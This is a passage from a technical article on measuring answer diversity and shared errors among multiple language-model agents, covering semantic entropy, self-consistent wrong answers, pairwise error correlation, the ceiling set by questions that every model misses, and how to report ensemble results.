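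The simplest measure is the number of different final answers, which works well when the answers are option letters or plain numbers. This count is two for both a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split, but the entropy of the vote shares, using natural logarithms, is 0.50 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

Free-form answers first need sorting into groups with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping responses that imply one another. A small model trained on natural language inference reads two responses together with the question and decides whether each follows from the other. The question matters because "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence. If the implication holds in both directions, the two responses go into the same group. The probability p(c)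 of a group c is the total probability of its responses, and the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all groups. In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The exponentials of these figures are about 2.6 and 1.4 effective answers, and the second is the Vendi score with a same-answer kernel.

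The grouping step makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the inference model's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were right for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a passage. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic groupings with human ones, and none matched perfectly. Researchers were still revising the method in late 2026. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the inference model with clusters of embeddings, which could again treat different answers as the same if the embedding model places "20%" and "5%" close together.

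A language model can also judge whether two responses differ, but it must be told which differences matter. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) defines meaningful difference separately for eight kinds of task. For example, two riddles should differ in their creative elements, while two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in strategy but should reach the same answer. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or different without seeing these definitions. The judgments of three models given the definitions correlated with the majority label at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.28 for a compression measure.

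The gap between the judges and the text scores was widest for questions with one correct answer. The judges matched the human majority on all 15 of these pairs, while embedding distance had a correlation of 0.43 and vocabulary 0.25. Fifteen pairs is a very small test, and Jain and colleagues left out mathematics problems because their annotators lacked the expertise. A judge that looks for different strategies would also call two agents diverse if they reached the same wrong number in different ways. When agents vote, developers should instead ask the judge whether the responses give the same final answer.

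### The variety of first answers in debates

Answer diversity correlated only weakly with accuracy in the largest test on debating agents. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small model answer each question and then revise their answers over several rounds. For each of 26,624 questions, they counted the different first answers. This count correlated with final accuracy at 0.070 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.019 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both correlations are statistically significant because there were so many questions, but they account for only 0.5% and 0.04% of the variation in accuracy.

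Even this small link is hard to interpret, because the study calls the outcome "final answer accuracy" in one place and "debate performance gain" in another. The agents' first answers varied more on harder datasets, where debate also helped more, so difficulty alone could produce a correlation between variety and the gain from debate. It would be unlikely to produce a positive correlation with final accuracy, since agents are less accurate on hard questions.

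Zhu and colleagues then increased the variety on purpose. They sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible. The right answer was among the five more often, in 91% of cases instead of 79% for Qwen and in 90% instead of 74% for Llama. Accuracy improved much less:

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
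|---|---|---|
| Vote over five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |

Varied first answers clearly improved the debate, but the result was only about one point better than a vote over five answers, and the method used ten samples. Selecting for variety also discards information about how popular each answer was. If six of ten samples give the right answer and the other four give four different wrong ones, a vote over all ten would be right, but this method starts the debate with one agent for the right answer and four for wrong ones.

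### When agents agree on a wrong answer

Every measure of answer diversity is at its minimum when all the agents agree, whether they are right or wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts its diversity measure to detecting answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The paper treats consistent errors, such as common misconceptions learned in training, as a separate problem.

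*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. The paper calls an error self-consistent if the model gave an equivalent wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 random samples. It reports how often semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, where guessing would score 50%. The result was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the questions, but only 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors.

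The poor result follows largely from the definition. When every sample agrees, entropy is at its minimum, so a wrong answer cannot have higher entropy than a right one. More worryingly, larger models don't seem to make fewer of these self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

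Adding a second model can reduce some of this false unanimity. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure understates how often the two would agree on an error in a single vote, because it leaves out questions where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples.

Strong agreement can be a very weak sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 72% and 58%. A developer therefore can't carry over a rule such as "trust 80% agreement" from one model to another.

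In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes. The link remained after controlling for benchmark performance.

### What contradictions reveal without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much shared error a developer can find by checking whether two models both accept a claim and its opposite. They used 15 open-weight models and four sets of paired claims.

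The models tended to say yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. Before any correction for this bias, contradictions exposed 71% to 98% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. When Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for a yes to remove the bias, the share fell to between 30% and 78%.

With the bias removed, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false on three of the four datasets, and the contradictions were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were. Without labels, the upper limit on shared error is too high to be useful. Its median was 71% to 94% for the models' unadjusted answers, while the actual rate was 2% to 33%.

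The check is also harder to use outside a benchmark. For open questions, a developer would first have to turn each conclusion into a claim and then write its opposite. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so a badly written opposite can make two correct agents look wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the average error correlation (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of the shared error, and the rest came from the probes' error rates. A developer who reported only φ would therefore overstate the benefit of mixing families.

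The probes' confidence helped to find the shared errors. A reviewer can rank the jointly accepted claims by the confidence of whichever probe is less sure of each claim. About 23% of the claims in the lowest-ranked 10% were false, compared with 10% of randomly selected claims. This ranking doesn't require labels for the claims under review, but the developer needs labeled data to train the probes and access to the models' activations.

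### Diversity measures that restate accuracy

Researchers can measure shared errors with an answer key, but some diversity measures that use one still mostly reflect accuracy. Kim tested five measures to see which predict the gain from a three-model vote, defined as the vote's accuracy minus that of its best member. The tests covered every group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA and 20 on MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions with free-form answers.

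The vote beat the group's best member in 0.61% of groups on MuSiQue, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 9.95% on MMLU-Pro. On average, the vote scored between 2.7 and 7.1 points below the best member. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. But the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

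This comparison slightly favours the single model, because Kim identified the best member using the same questions used in the comparison. When half the questions were used to choose the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote still won in only 16%, 13% and 3% of groups on the three benchmarks.

One of the five measures, strict diversity, is the share of questions that two agents do not both answer correctly. It is the sum of their double fault and their disagreement, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. By the identity given earlier, the disagreement plus twice the double fault equals 2 × (1 − mean accuracy). Subtracting one double fault from each side gives

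strict diversity = 2 × (1 − mean accuracy) − double fault.

Strict diversity is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for two agents that are each right 60% of the time and always fail together. It is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 for two agents that are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The pair that always fails together scores about twice as high as the independent pair because it makes more mistakes.

The same problem occurs with real models. In Kim's groups, the rank correlation between strict diversity and mean error rate was 0.991, 0.988 and 0.967 on the three benchmarks, so a developer who selected for strict diversity would have selected weak models. The formula doesn't force the correlation to be this high, because double fault can also vary.

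The other measures are disagreement, double fault, error overlap (a pair's double fault divided by its strict diversity) and focal diversity. Focal diversity depends on how widely the rest of the group fails on the questions a given member misses. It ranges from 0, when members always fail together, to 1, when they always fail alone. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the vote's gain on MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and MuSiQue, in that order. The last column adjusts for the best member's accuracy and the group's mean accuracy.

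| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.68, −0.57, −0.43 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.01 |
| Disagreement | −0.69, −0.62, −0.59 | 0.29, 0.25, −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48, −0.30, −0.18 | −0.40, −0.52, −0.18 |
| Error overlap | 0.52, 0.54, 0.52 | −0.21, −0.18, 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49, −0.50, −0.60 | 0.11, 0.09, −0.34 |

Without the adjustment, votes seem to do better when members disagree less and their errors overlap more. Much of this pattern comes from differences in ability, because groups with weak members disagree more and their votes often do worse than their best member. After the adjustment, the usual advice to prefer varied errors holds on the two multiple-choice benchmarks but not on MuSiQue.

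Double fault is the only measure with a negative adjusted correlation on all three benchmarks, but arithmetic explains part of that. Let D be the average double fault of the three pairs in a group and F the share of questions that all three members miss. Adding up the double faults of the pairs gives 3D, which counts a question once if exactly two members miss it and three times if all three do. The majority is therefore wrong on 3D − 2F of the questions. If B is the best member's accuracy, then

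gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

A higher double fault must lower the gain unless B or F also changes. The double fault therefore describes well why a vote failed, but its correlation with the gain isn't independent evidence that selecting for a low double fault would work. When Kim adjusted for the accuracy of all three members, the double fault's correlations with the gain weakened to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07, and the last could easily be zero. In a test on held-out questions, none of the five measures much improved a forecast of the gain that already used the three accuracies.

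### How often every agent fails

Chen uses β for the share of questions that all agents miss. No method that chooses among the agents' answers can have accuracy above 1 − β, because every available answer to those questions is wrong. This limit applies to voting and to routing, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right.

For two agents, β is the double fault. For larger groups, pairwise correlations don't determine β. In both of the three-agent groups described earlier, every pair has a φ of 0, but the ceilings differ. In the first group, all three agents are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so the ceiling is 75%. In the second, at least one agent is always right, so the ceiling is 100%, yet a majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

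In large groups, a few questions that defeat everyone can matter more than the average correlation. Suppose that every agent fails on 5% of questions and that each fails independently on 20% of the rest. For m agents,

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m.

This is 8.8% for two agents and 5.03% for five, and it never falls below 5%. The standard model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations has no such minimum, so its predicted β keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. On competition mathematics, the prediction was accurate for pairs of models but fell further below the observed rate as the group grew. Using the separate correlation of every pair instead of an average raised the prediction for all 67 models only from 2.1% to 2.3%, while the observed rate was 5.2%.

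| Task | Questions | All models wrong (95% interval) | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0% (0–3%) | 84.6% | 100% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | 77% | 87.3% |

The intervals are wide because each is based on between zero and 17 questions that every model missed, but they still limit the possible gain. On competition mathematics, the lower end of the interval is 3.0%, so the ceiling is probably no higher than 97%. No method of choosing among these models' answers is likely to beat the best model by more than about 13 points.

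The two rows for graduate science use the same set of questions, with and without answer options. Removing the options lowered the models' average accuracy from 66% to 51% on the questions common to both versions, and β rose from about zero to 12.7%. Guessing probably accounts for some of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss a question would be 0.75^52, or about one in three million. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test with many models is therefore weak evidence that any of them knew the answer.

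The ceiling set by perfect selection is hard to reach. On an easier mix of benchmarks with 15 models, perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. Chen's trained router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Asking a language model to pick the best model for each question did no better, because it picked the same model every time.

Pairwise correlation is still useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared votes among three different models with votes among three samples from the best one. The average error correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples. The mixed groups gained 2.7 points more on average, and their advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 random divisions of the samples. On competition mathematics, where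 the correlation between models was higher, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

### Reporting on a group of agents

To test whether a group's errors are independent, a developer needs a sample of questions like those the agents will face, along with the correct answers. The developer must then extract each agent's conclusion, and mistakes in this step can look like shared errors. Kim's software originally took the first letter after a cue, so it could read "Final answer: ANSWER: C" as a vote for A. Correcting this changed 233 of 10,891 answers. Chen found that an early version of the grading software had understated one verbose model's accuracy by 26 points. If the software misreads a format that several agents use, it will mark their correct conclusions wrong together, and φ will rise.

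The developer should report responses without a readable answer separately. Counting them as wrong mixes formatting problems with mistakes, but dropping the questions makes the sample easier. On MMLU-Pro, Kim left out questions where any model's answer was missing, and models were about 19 points more accurate on the remaining questions than on those left out. For multiple-choice questions, the developer should also shuffle the options, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that part of the agreement among samples came from a bias toward options in certain positions.

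With the answers marked, the developer can calculate each agent's accuracy, the vote's accuracy, φ for every pair and the share of questions that all agents miss. The share of questions on which two agents give the *same* wrong answer is also worth reporting, because those errors harm a vote most. A fair test compares the vote with the best single agent, chosen on one part of the sample and tested on another. Reading the questions that every agent missed also helps, since the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

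Each figure needs a confidence interval. For φ, the developer can resample the questions at random with replacement, keeping the same number of questions, and recalculate φ. The middle 95% of the results from a thousand resamples gives an approximate interval. Each resample must keep all the agents' answers to a question together, or the overlap in their errors will be lost. For the share of questions that all agents miss, the exact binomial interval that Chen uses works even when the count is zero. If at least one agent answers each of 100 questions correctly, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

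Small samples can't detect small changes in φ. When φ is near zero, the 95% interval for one pair of agents extends about 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of questions. This margin is 0.20 for 100 questions and 0.10 for 400. Narrowing it to 0.04, the size of the persona effect in the medical-diagnosis study, would take about 2,400 questions.

Suppose a developer tests three agents on 400 questions, first with one shared prompt and then with three personas. The results might look like this, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets:

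| | Shared prompt | Three personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one agent | 74% (70–78%) | 74% (70–78%) |
| Accuracy of the vote | 74.8% (70–79%) | 75.3% (71–79%) |
| Average φ | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) | 0.69 (0.63–0.76) |
| All three wrong | 17.8% (14–22%) | 17.8% (14–22%) |
| Style: embedding dispersion | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The dispersion score is labeled separately because it measures how differently the agents write, which may matter to users who read several responses. In this example, the personas more than doubled the score, while the three agents were still equivalent to about 1.25 independent votes. The developer could reasonably keep the personas for their style, but would have no evidence that they made the vote more reliable.
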